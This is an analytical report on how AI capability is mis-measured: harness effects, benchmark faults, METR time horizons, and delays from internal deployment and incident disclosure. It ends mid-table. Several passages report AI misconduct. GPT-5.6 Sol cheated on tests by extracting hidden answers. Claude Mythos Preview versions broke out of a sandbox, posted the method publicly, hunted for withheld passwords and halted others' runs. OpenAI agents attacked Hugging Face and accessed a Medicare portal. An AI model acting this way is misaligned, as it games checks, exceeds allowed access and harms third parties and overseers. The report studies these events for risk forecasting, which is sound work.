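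Evaluation awareness can distort a measure of a system's inclinations even if it doesn't affect measured ability. A system that recognizes it is being tested might solve every problem as well as it can and still behave more cautiously than it would in ordinary use, and a larger token budget would not correct that distortion.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation recorded two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, 62.7 percent in one set-up and 99.9 percent in the other. The benchmark consists of game-like puzzles without instructions, and a system has to explore each one, work out the rules and the goal, and make a plan.

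The gap between the two scores comes from the harness, the software that connects the model to the puzzles. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the Standard harness lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With OpenAI's systems, the other harness, the Provider Adapter, preserves the state of the model's reasoning, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Astra was already at its maximum reasoning effort when it scored 62.7 percent (EconoTimes, 2026), so a higher effort setting could not have closed the gap.

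Astra scored 99.9 percent with a harness that preserved its own reasoning, which is good evidence about what it can do with that help. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, is partly right, since the model did much worse without the harness. But the harness didn't solve the puzzles by itself. Preserving a system's reasoning is more like letting a student keep their working than giving them the answers.

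The same problem had already appeared with an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI reported 38.3 percent with two settings that preserved the reasoning and summarised older material. That score put it ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent.

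François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded by ruling out any harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He accepted general-purpose settings that are available to all of a company's customers. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies makes comparison harder, but thought this was acceptable if the settings and costs are clearly reported.

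Astra's score of 62.7 percent is better for comparing it with another company's model, because the Standard harness gives every model the same conditions. Policymakers deciding what precautions Astra needs are better served by the 99.9 percent score, because the model could already do that well on the day of the test. Safeguards based on the lower score would be designed for a weaker system than Astra.

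Neither score measures risk. ARC Prize calls its benchmark a limited evaluation in closed environments and says a near-perfect score doesn't prove that a system has general intelligence. A policymaker worried about cyberattacks would learn more from a cyberattack test that brings out what the system can do.

### When the laboratory does better than real users

Testers can also get more out of a system than its users will. McFadyen's team allowed up to 999 submissions per run and counted a run as a success if any of them was right, but someone with a real problem usually has no answer key to identify the right one. When the researchers counted only the first or last answer in runs without feedback, the success rate fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on the medical benchmark, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

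Skilled labour adds to the difference between test results and everyday use. According to Starace, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent two to three weeks of engineers' time tuning scaffolds for two of its models, which few users would do. A policymaker who assumes that everyday users get similar results will overestimate what most people can do with AI, and may impose restrictions that the actual danger doesn't justify.

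This is a fair point about the typical user, but catastrophic risk depends more on the most capable users. A hostile government, a rich criminal group, or the company that built the model can pay for engineers and large token budgets. Some dangerous tasks also provide their own feedback. For example, a hacker can tell whether a break-in worked without an answer key.

Set-ups also keep improving after a test is over. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note that better scaffolding can make new safeguards necessary even if the model stays the same. A laboratory result that is beyond most users in March may be within their reach by September. Even an elaborate test can fall short, and the UK AI Security Institute acknowledges that it may generally underestimate the most that models can do.

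The objection is strongest when a test provides help that no attacker could obtain, such as confirmation that a secret weapon design is correct. Otherwise, it makes sense to report results at several budgets, as McFadyen's team recommends. These results indicate a range from what almost anyone could achieve to what a well-funded group could.

### Turning a shortfall into a delay

A modeller often needs to know how far a decision-maker's perception of an AI's ability lags behind its actual ability. If ability grows at a steady exponential rate, the modeller can convert the amount by which tests understate it directly into a lag in months.

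Suppose true ability A doubles every d months, so that after t months it is A(t) = A(0) × 2^(t/d). Tests show only 1/g of it. Dividing by g is the same as moving back along the growth curve by

delay = d × log₂(g)

where log₂(g) is the number of doublings needed to multiply something by g. If tests show half of true ability, g is 2 and the delay is one doubling time. With a doubling time of four months, perception is four months late. If tests show a quarter, it is eight months late.

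A government might plan to act once AI can complete hacking tasks that take a human expert eight hours. Suppose a model reaches that level in January, but testing brings out only half its ability, so its measured level is four hours. If ability keeps doubling every four months, the measured level won't reach eight hours until May, when the best model can actually complete sixteen-hour tasks.

Faster progress shortens the delay but does not reduce the error. With a doubling time of two months, the same tests would be only two months late, but the government would still see half of what the best model can do.

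The formula only works for a quantity that can keep doubling, such as the length of tasks a system can complete or the compute used to train it. It doesn't work for percentage scores, which can't go above 100. Astra's higher score is about 1.6 times its lower one, but putting 1.6 into the formula would be meaningless. The delay in Astra's case would be the time until some model scores 99.9 percent in the Standard harness.

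The gains that Davidson's group measured fit, at least roughly. If the training compute behind leading models doubled every six months, and testers overlooked an enhancement worth a fivefold increase in that compute, their view of the abilities that the enhancement improves would be about 14 months out of date.

When several aspects of a test each fall short, the shortfalls multiply and the delays they cause add up. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine nine aspects, such as the tools and the prompt, each of which brings out 90 percent of what it could. If they don't interact, the test shows only 39 percent of the system's ability. With ability doubling every four months, the test results are then about five and a half months behind the system's actual ability. In practice the aspects do interact, and a strength in one can partly make up for a weakness in another.

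A modeller can use the same formula when laboratory tests show more capability than people achieve in real use. If the tests show twice what the relevant users can achieve, g is one half and the delay is minus four months, so perceived danger is four months ahead of actual danger.

In practice, g comes from comparing results on an ordinary test with results on the best test available. The best test may also miss some of the ability, in which case the delay calculated from g is a minimum.

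The shortfall may also change over time. If newer models benefit more from large budgets but testers keep using small ones, g will grow. Suppose true ability doubles every four months and g doubles every year. Measured ability would then double every six months, and the delay would lengthen by four months each year. A forecaster who extended the measured trend would underestimate both the current level of ability and the speed of progress.

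If testing catches up, the error goes the other way. Suppose g falls from 2 to 1 over a year in which true ability doubles three times. Measured ability would double four times, so progress would appear to have sped up because the tests had improved. The UK AI Security Institute saw minimal and advanced scaffolds converge, which could similarly make results from minimal scaffolds rise faster than the best agents improved.

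## Benchmarks and published studies that misstate ability

Weak elicitation makes an AI system look less able than it is, so a forecaster who corrected only for this would always revise estimates upward. But benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, have other faults, and some of these faults make systems look more able than they are.

| Fault | Effect on apparent ability | Reason |
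|---|---|---|
| The questions or answers were in the training data | Too high | The model can remember instead of working the answer out |
| The scoring accepts incomplete work | Too high | Bad answers pass |
| The tasks are tidier than real work | Too high | Real jobs have unclear goals and missing information |
| The scoring rejects correct work | Too low | Good answers fail |
| The hardest tasks are too easy | Too low | The score stops rising while ability continues to grow |
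| A study used an old or weak model | Too low | Readers take the result to be about current AI |

### Coding benchmarks with broken tasks

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model reads a problem description and changes the code, and hidden tests check the result. AI companies widely used the scores to show how well their models could do software engineering on their own.

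The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the models or the benchmark limited further gains. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of these problems. In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required specific details that the description never mentioned. For example, one problem's tests relied on a function called get_annotation and failed working solutions that didn't include it. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features missing from the description.

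That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16 percent of the benchmark. A model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6 percent, so the best models were already close to the ceiling. Anyone who took the slow rise in scores to mean that progress was slowing would have underestimated these models.

But OpenAI also found that some of the problems were in the models' training data, which raises scores. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about the parameter from a later version of the software. OpenAI then used GPT-5 to question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at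 least some of the problems.

OpenAI recommended switching to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that one too. Scores on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark), and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimated that about 30 percent of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

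If about 30 percent of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3 percent must be passing some of them. Some of these passes may come from tests that check too little and accept incomplete work. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI agents chose it in 4.1 percent. Other tasks have tests that are too strict, as in the older benchmark. The score alone doesn't show which fault matters more for a given model.

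### A mathematics benchmark with faulty problems

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by experts. Its publisher, the research organisation Epoch AI, originally estimated that 7 percent of the problems contained errors, such as an ambiguous question or a wrong answer in the key. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

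Epoch AI released a corrected version, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, in June. Its changelog lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, which leaves 338. The update therefore dealt with errors in 42 percent of the original 350 problems, six times the share Epoch had first estimated.

Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores across the board and left the ranking of models broadly similar. The errors had therefore made the models look weaker than they were. This mattered little for comparing one company's model with another's, but a government that planned to act once a model reached a fixed score would have acted too late.

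The original error estimate also affected Epoch AI's calculation of how much of the benchmark the models of the time could not solve. Epoch AI set aside 10 percent of the problems as faulty, a figure it chose to be cautious, since it then knew of uncorrected errors in only 2 percent. It concluded that another 20 percent were probably too hard for the models.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

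METR measures AI ability in human working time. It times skilled people on a set of software tasks and gives the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it should complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this comes from fitting a curve to the results. It can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

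where p(t) is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, h is the time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden method to get a better result. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored these attempts.

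| How METR scored detected cheating | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The estimates differ so much because they depend on a few long tasks. If b is 1, a model with a time horizon of 11.3 hours would complete 92 percent of one-hour tasks, and a model with a horizon of 270 hours would complete nearly all of them. On 16-hour tasks, the first model would succeed 41 percent of the time and the second 94 percent. Changing the score on a few long tasks can therefore move the horizon by hundreds of hours. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

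None of the three scoring rules gives the model's real ability. Scoring a cheating attempt as a failure assumes the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while scoring it as a success assumes it could have. METR considers none of the figures robust. It concluded from OpenAI's other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that at 11.3 hours the model would be roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

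Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about four and a half doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, the choice of scoring rule alone could shift someone's estimate of the model's ability by about 18 months of progress. Undetected cheating also counts as success, so a model that got better at hiding its cheating would get a longer time horizon without becoming better at the tasks.

Measuring the strongest models was difficult even without cheating. By May 2026, METR warned that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable because its test set had too few tasks that long. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and some prominent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had no published time horizon when METR last updated its page.

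In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's next set of results and warned that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relied on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse when a task called for judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful.

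### Tidy tasks and real work

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" in the International AI Safety Report for the mismatch between how AI systems perform in tests before release and in the real world. The METR results suggest one reason. Computers can easily score tasks that have a clear right answer, so benchmarks contain many of them, and AI companies can also train their models on similar tasks.

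METR acknowledges that its tasks are "cleaner" than most real work. In its studies, AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole work than when automatic tests scored it. METR's estimates of how long the tasks take humans are probably also too long, because the people it hires don't know the project they are working on. If someone familiar with the project would need half as long, a two-hour time horizon would be one hour when measured against that person.

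Naam uses OpenAI's data on how its own staff use AI to make a stronger version of this criticism. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI completed 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly than METR's trend would predict. His evidence comes mostly from OpenAI and Google, because Anthropic has not released similar data. Records of everyday use may also be biased, since staff choose which tasks to give to AI and may not give it some that it could do.

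A randomised trial by Hong and colleagues is the strongest evidence that test scores can overstate the danger from AI. In the trial, 153 novices attempted a series of biology laboratory tasks, some with access to AI and some without. Of those with AI, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, even though leading models can answer expert-level science questions.

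These percentages amount to only about four people who completed the sequence with AI and five who did so without it. With so few completions, a rough 95 percent interval for AI's effect runs from cutting the completion rate by almost four-fifths to nearly tripling it. A large benefit is therefore still possible, although the trial is evidence against the idea that these models let most beginners complete the whole sequence. The trial also used models from mid-2025, and later ones may help more.

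METR's studies of software developers show how quickly such results can go out of date. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down, but by February 2026 METR (2026) had new data suggesting that more recent models sped developers up considerably. Although the follow-up trial tested developers on real work, it probably understated AI's usefulness, because some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the trial, when they expected AI to speed the work up.

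### Academic studies of outdated models

Many officials, doctors and lawyers learn about AI from academic studies, which often test models well behind the best available. To measure how far behind, Gringras and Salahshoor searched a large index of research for papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models, and found 112,303. An AI model then screened the titles and abstracts and identified 18,574 papers that tested named models on applied tasks in fields such as medicine, law, education and coding.

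One study compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available when the paper's researchers ran their tests. It used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and on which GPT-5 scores 150. Among the 12,668 papers that could be scored, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic released those two models nine months apart, so the gap is equivalent to roughly a year of progress at that pace. The gap was also growing by about 4 points a year.

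The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests are assumed to have taken place. Fewer than a fifth of the papers with readable full text gave the date of their tests, and for the rest Gringras and Salahshoor generally assumed testing 180 days before publication. In the 746 papers that gave a date and could be scored, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months at the same pace, though these may be more careful papers. Assuming a one-year delay for the undated papers lowers the overall median to 3.83 points, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. The median stays above zero under every assumption they tried.

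The comparison includes only public models, so the gap to the best models inside AI companies could be larger. It also measures the gap at the time of testing, and AI keeps improving while the paper is in review and as long as people cite it. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was still the most common main model in papers from early 2026.

Old results do more harm when readers don't know which model they apply to. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5 percent of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general instead of the model tested. Of the papers with readable full text that studied models with an optional reasoning mode, only 21 percent said whether it was on. Someone who reads that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease may not realise that the study used an old model with its reasoning mode off.

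These findings don't prove that the studies reached the wrong conclusions, because Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, and a better model might fail in the same way. They expected papers with negative conclusions about AI to use more outdated models than papers with positive ones, but found no significant difference, so their study gives no reason to distrust negative findings in particular. As with weak elicitation, though, an old model's failure is weaker evidence than its success.

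### Dangerous abilities that common benchmarks leave out

A benchmark can accurately measure everything it tests and still miss the abilities that matter most for catastrophe. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared six well-known benchmarks with the EU's Code of Practice for the most capable AI models, which lists abilities and tendencies that could create large-scale risks. They used a language model to classify 194,955 questions by which of these abilities or tendencies, if any, each one tested. They developed the method using 597 questions that human experts had labelled.

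On average, 61.6 percent of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and another 31.2 percent concerned unreliable performance. None of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own, which are the abilities most closely linked to losing control of AI.

The result covers only six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge, reasoning and bias. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, even though coding ability matters for developing AI. The six also don't include the specialised safety tests that groups such as METR run, so the result doesn't show that nobody tests for these abilities. But an official who sees only the popular scores may be falsely reassured by the lack of evidence.

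A modeller can't treat a test that misses an ability entirely like one that shows half of it. In the delay formula, g is true ability divided by what the tests show, so g is undefined if they show nothing. Perceived danger from that ability stays where it was, however fast the ability grows, until someone runs a different test or an incident reveals it.

### Why one correction factor is not enough

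Benchmark errors vary between models, so a forecaster can't correct every result by multiplying it by the same number. In January 2026, METR (2026) remeasured models with a larger set of tasks and new software for running them. The estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 percent.

A forecaster who had seen only the change for GPT-5 might have raised every older estimate by 55 percent. For the version of GPT-4 whose estimate fell by 57 percent, this would have given a time horizon about 3.6 times as long as the new measurement. The new figures aren't final either, but they show that one change to a benchmark can raise the estimates for some models and lower them for others.

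Such errors also affect the measured speed of progress. With the new tasks, METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Over three years, the old rate would multiply the time horizon by about 100, and the new rate by about 330.

The same percentage error in a model's time horizon can reflect a small or a large error in measured ability, depending on the length of the tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks. It found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond that range longer tasks were clearly harder. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore took a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A test that understates a model's time horizon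 by half could hide a little of its ability in the first range and much more in the second.

Forecasters should therefore correct each benchmark for the faults that audits have found, and allow for remaining errors in either direction. In the delay formula, this means trying values of g both above and below 1. Consulting more people doesn't reduce the uncertainty if they have all read the same score, because they will share its error.

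## Systems used inside AI companies before outsiders know of them

AI companies start using their newest models before announcing them, when hardly anyone outside the company can test or study them. Outsiders can't learn about a model from better tests if they don't know it exists.

Internal deployment is the use of an AI system inside the company that built it, before or without public release. The disclosure lag is the time between when a company learns a fact and when the people who could respond to it learn it.

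### Why the strongest systems start inside

Part of the delay before a model's release is ordinary product work. *Under the Radar*, a 2026 analysis from the America First Policy Institute, a conservative American think tank, says that engineers need weeks to make a new model refuse harmful requests, build the infrastructure to run it cheaply, and improve it at important tasks. Meanwhile, staff can use the unfinished version. OpenAI announced its o3 model in December 2024 and released it four months later.

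Companies also have a commercial reason to delay releasing a model. One that writes software and runs experiments can help build its successor, and selling it would give competitors the same help. According to the institute, Anthropic reports that its staff produced eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before 2025, and that AI wrote more than 80 percent of that code.

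Internal deployment affects perceived risk most when the hidden system speeds up AI research. Outsiders who don't know about a model that is good at chemistry are wrong about that one model, but a hidden model that is good at AI research also helps produce stronger ones, so outsiders' knowledge falls further behind the longer it stays hidden.

Better algorithms currently cut the computation needed to reach a given level of performance to about a third each year. In a hypothetical case from *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), an internal AI system raises this yearly gain from threefold to ninefold, so the company makes what used to be a year's progress in six months. The report calls this a tripling of the rate of progress, but it is a doubling, since two threefold gains in a row make a ninefold one. A company that kept its work private for six months would then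 be hiding a threefold gain, rather than the 1.7-fold gain it would have hidden at the old speed.

### The argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors*

Stix and most of her co-authors work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. Their argument has five main premises:

1. The most capable systems exist first inside the companies that build them.
2. Companies have growing reasons to keep them there. AI researchers are their scarcest workers, and the first company to build AI with human-level general ability might take most of the market.
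3. Internal systems may have weaker safeguards than released ones, less testing and more access to the company's computers.
4. AI systems that do AI research would help to build better ones, which would do still more of the research, so progress could accelerate sharply.
5. Outsiders might not notice. They couldn't try the systems themselves, and improvements in software need no visible purchases of extra hardware.

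They conclude that an AI system with unintended aims, or a few people in control of a very capable one, could gain a great deal of power before any government knew there was something to respond to. In this report's terms, true risk would rise while perceived risk did not change.

The first premise is close to true by definition, and the second had some support in 2025. OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. An Anthropic employee said that in May 2022 the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT, which came out six months later. Safe Superintelligence plans to release nothing until it has built superintelligence. But Stix and colleagues found only a handful of cases, and they praise one of the delays as cautious, OpenAI's decision to hold back a voice-copying system for over a year.

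The third premise was mostly conjecture. Researchers train "helpful-only" models that never refuse a request, and staff could use these internally. Companies also have less reason to improve the safety of a product that customers won't see. But Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was no public evidence of what internal systems were allowed to do.

### The "hidden frontier" argument

*The Hidden AI Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025), by Acharya and Delaney, reaches a similar conclusion from the standpoint of American national security. Delaney works at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The argument runs as follows:

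1. Each major model spends months in internal use, and the reasons for keeping it there grow as it gets better at research.
2. Internal models are therefore the first to develop dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or designing biological weapons.
3. Foreign governments have strong reasons to steal or sabotage them, and the models may also misbehave without any sabotage.
4. Because these models help to build later ones, a fault or a hidden instruction in one could pass to its successors.
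5. Market forces won't produce enough security. It costs a lot and slows a company down, some of it benefits rivals equally, and a company can't install it overnight after a breach.

The government needs to see what companies have built and help to protect it. The research organisation RAND has a five-level security scale, and security at the highest level could withstand the world's best attackers. Google described its Gemini 2.5 model as in line with level two.

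Acharya and Delaney see one advantage in the hidden period, which Stix and her co-authors treat mainly as a danger. Companies could give defenders early access to a new model to find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers can use a public version. This is a good reason to delay release, but not to keep the model secret, since the defenders have to know it exists.

### What happened inside Anthropic

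Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes an internal deployment in unusual detail. The model showed signs of strong abilities during training, which worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it kept a model out of its staff's coding tools while specialists tested its behaviour for 24 hours. They found no evidence of coherent hidden aims, and Anthropic made an early version available for internal use on 24 February 2026.

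Anthropic then observed a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all involving early versions. In one test, a simulated user told the model to break out of a secured computer and send a message to a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Early versions also searched for passwords that Anthropic had chosen not to give them. When a researcher asked one of them to stop a test run, it shut down other people's runs too.

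Anthropic thinks the model was taking reckless shortcuts to finish its tasks and that the risk was manageable. But it says that when it first deployed the early versions, it did not know how much risk they posed. The 24-hour test missed the most worrying behaviour, partly because it included too few of the long tasks on which that behaviour appeared.

This supports the third premise of Stix and her co-authors, at least on testing. It also shows that a company can misjudge how dangerous its own model is. A forecaster who assumes that company leaders see the danger accurately from the first day of internal use is probably overestimating what they know.

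OpenAI has adopted a similar check. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment test that can block internal use, and its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, adds close monitoring of the models its staff use. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in some evaluations, which matters because monitoring at Anthropic caught what the test had missed.

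The evidence for the accelerating loop is weaker. Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because research also needs computing power. Doubling the pace would, by its calculation, require a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. Anthropic also investigated several early claims that the model had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were smaller than first claimed.

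By Anthropic's own index of ability, its models improved 1.9 to 4.3 times as fast in the latest period as before. The company attributes this to advances by human researchers. Its most direct evidence is interviews with those researchers about confidential work, and Anthropic says this is also the evidence it is least able to substantiate publicly. It gave some outside reviewers more detail, but everyone else has to decide how far to trust its account of the cause, which matters most for the speed of the loop.

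### When outsiders found out

The table gives the known dates in 2026 for six systems. "Unknown" means that no public source has established the date.

| System | First internal use | First outside test | Announcement | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Unknown | By 24 January | 5 February | 5 February |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | By March | 7 April | 7 April, to selected partners only |
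| GPT-5.5 | Unknown | By 2 April | April | April |
| GPT-6 Astra | Unknown | Unknown, but before release | By 7 August | From 3 September, to selected customers first |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Unknown | Unknown | By 28 September, through the press | Planned for October, then postponed |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | Unknown | Unknown | September | None by 6 October |

Only one of the six rows has a date for first internal use, so outsiders can't calculate an average disclosure lag for the industry. For Mythos Preview, the lag from widespread internal use to the announcement was 42 days. That is a minimum, because the people who trained and first tested the model knew about it earlier.

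Outside testers usually see a model only shortly before the public does. Apollo Research received Claude Opus 4.6 twelve days before its release and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take much longer. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days. METR got four weeks with GPT-5 in 2025, which seems to be the longest documented access for a recent model. The dates for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that an AI model researched and its human editor only spot-checked.

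### Converting the wait into ability

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024. A three-month lag therefore corresponds to about 3.5 to 3.75 points, a bit less than half the difference between the scores of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

| Estimate of the lag | Length | Points on the index |
|---|---|---|
| A reader of the *AI 2027* review, on coding models | About 1 month | 1.2 |
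| Claude Mythos Preview, internal use to announcement | 42 days | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| America First Policy Institute, on the industry in early 2026 | About 2 months | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Redwood Research, on the value of inside information | 2.5 months | 2.9 to 3.1 |

A slightly different measure comes from Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, in which a well-connected researcher guesses that access to a company's private information would be about as useful as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, from 2.5 months in the future. The company staff the researcher had asked gave a similar median estimate. Most legislators hear far fewer rumours, so they are probably further behind.

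These conversions assume that ability rises smoothly, but it often jumps when a company finishes a new model. Epoch AI found that the best models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, and by 8 points. At the yearly rate, four months would equal only about 5 points. Mythos Preview was a large jump, so the gap outsiders didn't know about in March was probably larger than the 1.7 points in the table.

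The disclosure lag adds to the delay from weak testing. If weak testing puts the results four months behind, outsiders who see them 42 days late are almost five and a half months behind.

### Whether competition has shortened the wait

*AI 2027* had given one reader the impression that a leading company would use a strong model privately for at least four months. Commenting on Lifland and Kokotajlo's review of the scenario on the AI Futures Project blog, the reader suggested that the public was getting the best coding models after only about a month. Claude Opus 4.6 came out 2 months and 12 days after Opus 4.5, and Anthropic didn't seem to have had the newer model when it released the older one. The reader admitted to speculating, but someone who appeared to be one of the review's two writers agreed in a reply.

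Competition makes this plausible, since a company that holds back a good product for six months gives its rivals that long to win its customers. But the exchange dates from early 2026, around the time Anthropic started using Mythos Preview, which it never released to the public. By 12 June, three and a half months after that internal use began, people could use a newer model, Claude Fable 5. According to the America First Policy Institute, Fable 5 is a version of Anthropic's Mythos 5 with reduced abilities in hacking, biology and AI research, so the public still couldn't see for itself what the stronger model could do in those areas.

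OpenAI postponed GPT-6.1 Astra to have more time to meet its safety criteria, but released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November. A week later, the Brazilian news article *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (Exame, 2026) summarised an Axios investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen people. Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic said that their companies' unreleased models beat every released one at mathematics, science and AI research, had become harder to control, and in some cases might never reach the public. Neither company has announced a general halt to releases.

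Governments can also lengthen the wait for access. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and let officials approve access customer by customer. Officials learned about the model before most potential users could use it.

Competition has probably shortened the time companies wait before releasing ordinary upgrades. But an average lag for released models leaves out the models that companies consider too dangerous to release, and those matter most in a forecast of catastrophe. A modeller could reasonably use a lag of one to two months for routine models and a much longer lag, with a wide range, for the most dangerous ones.

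A company can withhold a model from the public and still disclose what it can do. Anthropic published a system card of more than 200 pages for Mythos Preview on the day it announced that the public wouldn't get the model, and anyone who read the card learned about the model's hacking ability. But many people form their view of AI from the products they use. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* warns that a large gap between public and internal models makes it more likely that AI will outpace society's ability to understand and react to it. Withholding a dangerous model may therefore reduce true risk while widening the perception gap.

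### Incidents that come to light late

Outsiders can learn what a system has done even later than they learn that it exists. A company has to notice an incident before it can disclose it, and each step adds a delay.

In one 2026 case, an OpenAI system gained access to a Medicare portal on 18 June. OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the access. OpenAI itself didn't know for the first 44 to 74 of those days, depending on when in August it found out. It then took the remaining 10 to 40 days to tell the government.

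A victim can shorten the first delay by disclosing the attack. OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible, and OpenAI published its account on 21 July. A break-in that nobody notices, or one that stays inside the developer's own network, may take much longer to become public.

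When incidents are increasing, late reports also make the number look smaller. If incidents double every four months and each takes 84 days to reach the government, the monthly count officials see is about 62 percent of the number that occurred that month, even when every company eventually reports everything.

A forecaster who counted the public incidents in August would have had a very incomplete list, because more reports came in the autumn. In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would disclose more cases of models acting without permission, none as severe as those already public (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will disclose more incidents of rogue AI models*). In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control" (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement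 with four firms*).

### What the law requires

No law in force in December 2026 makes a company announce publicly that it has started using a new model internally.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Internal use | Deadline for reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
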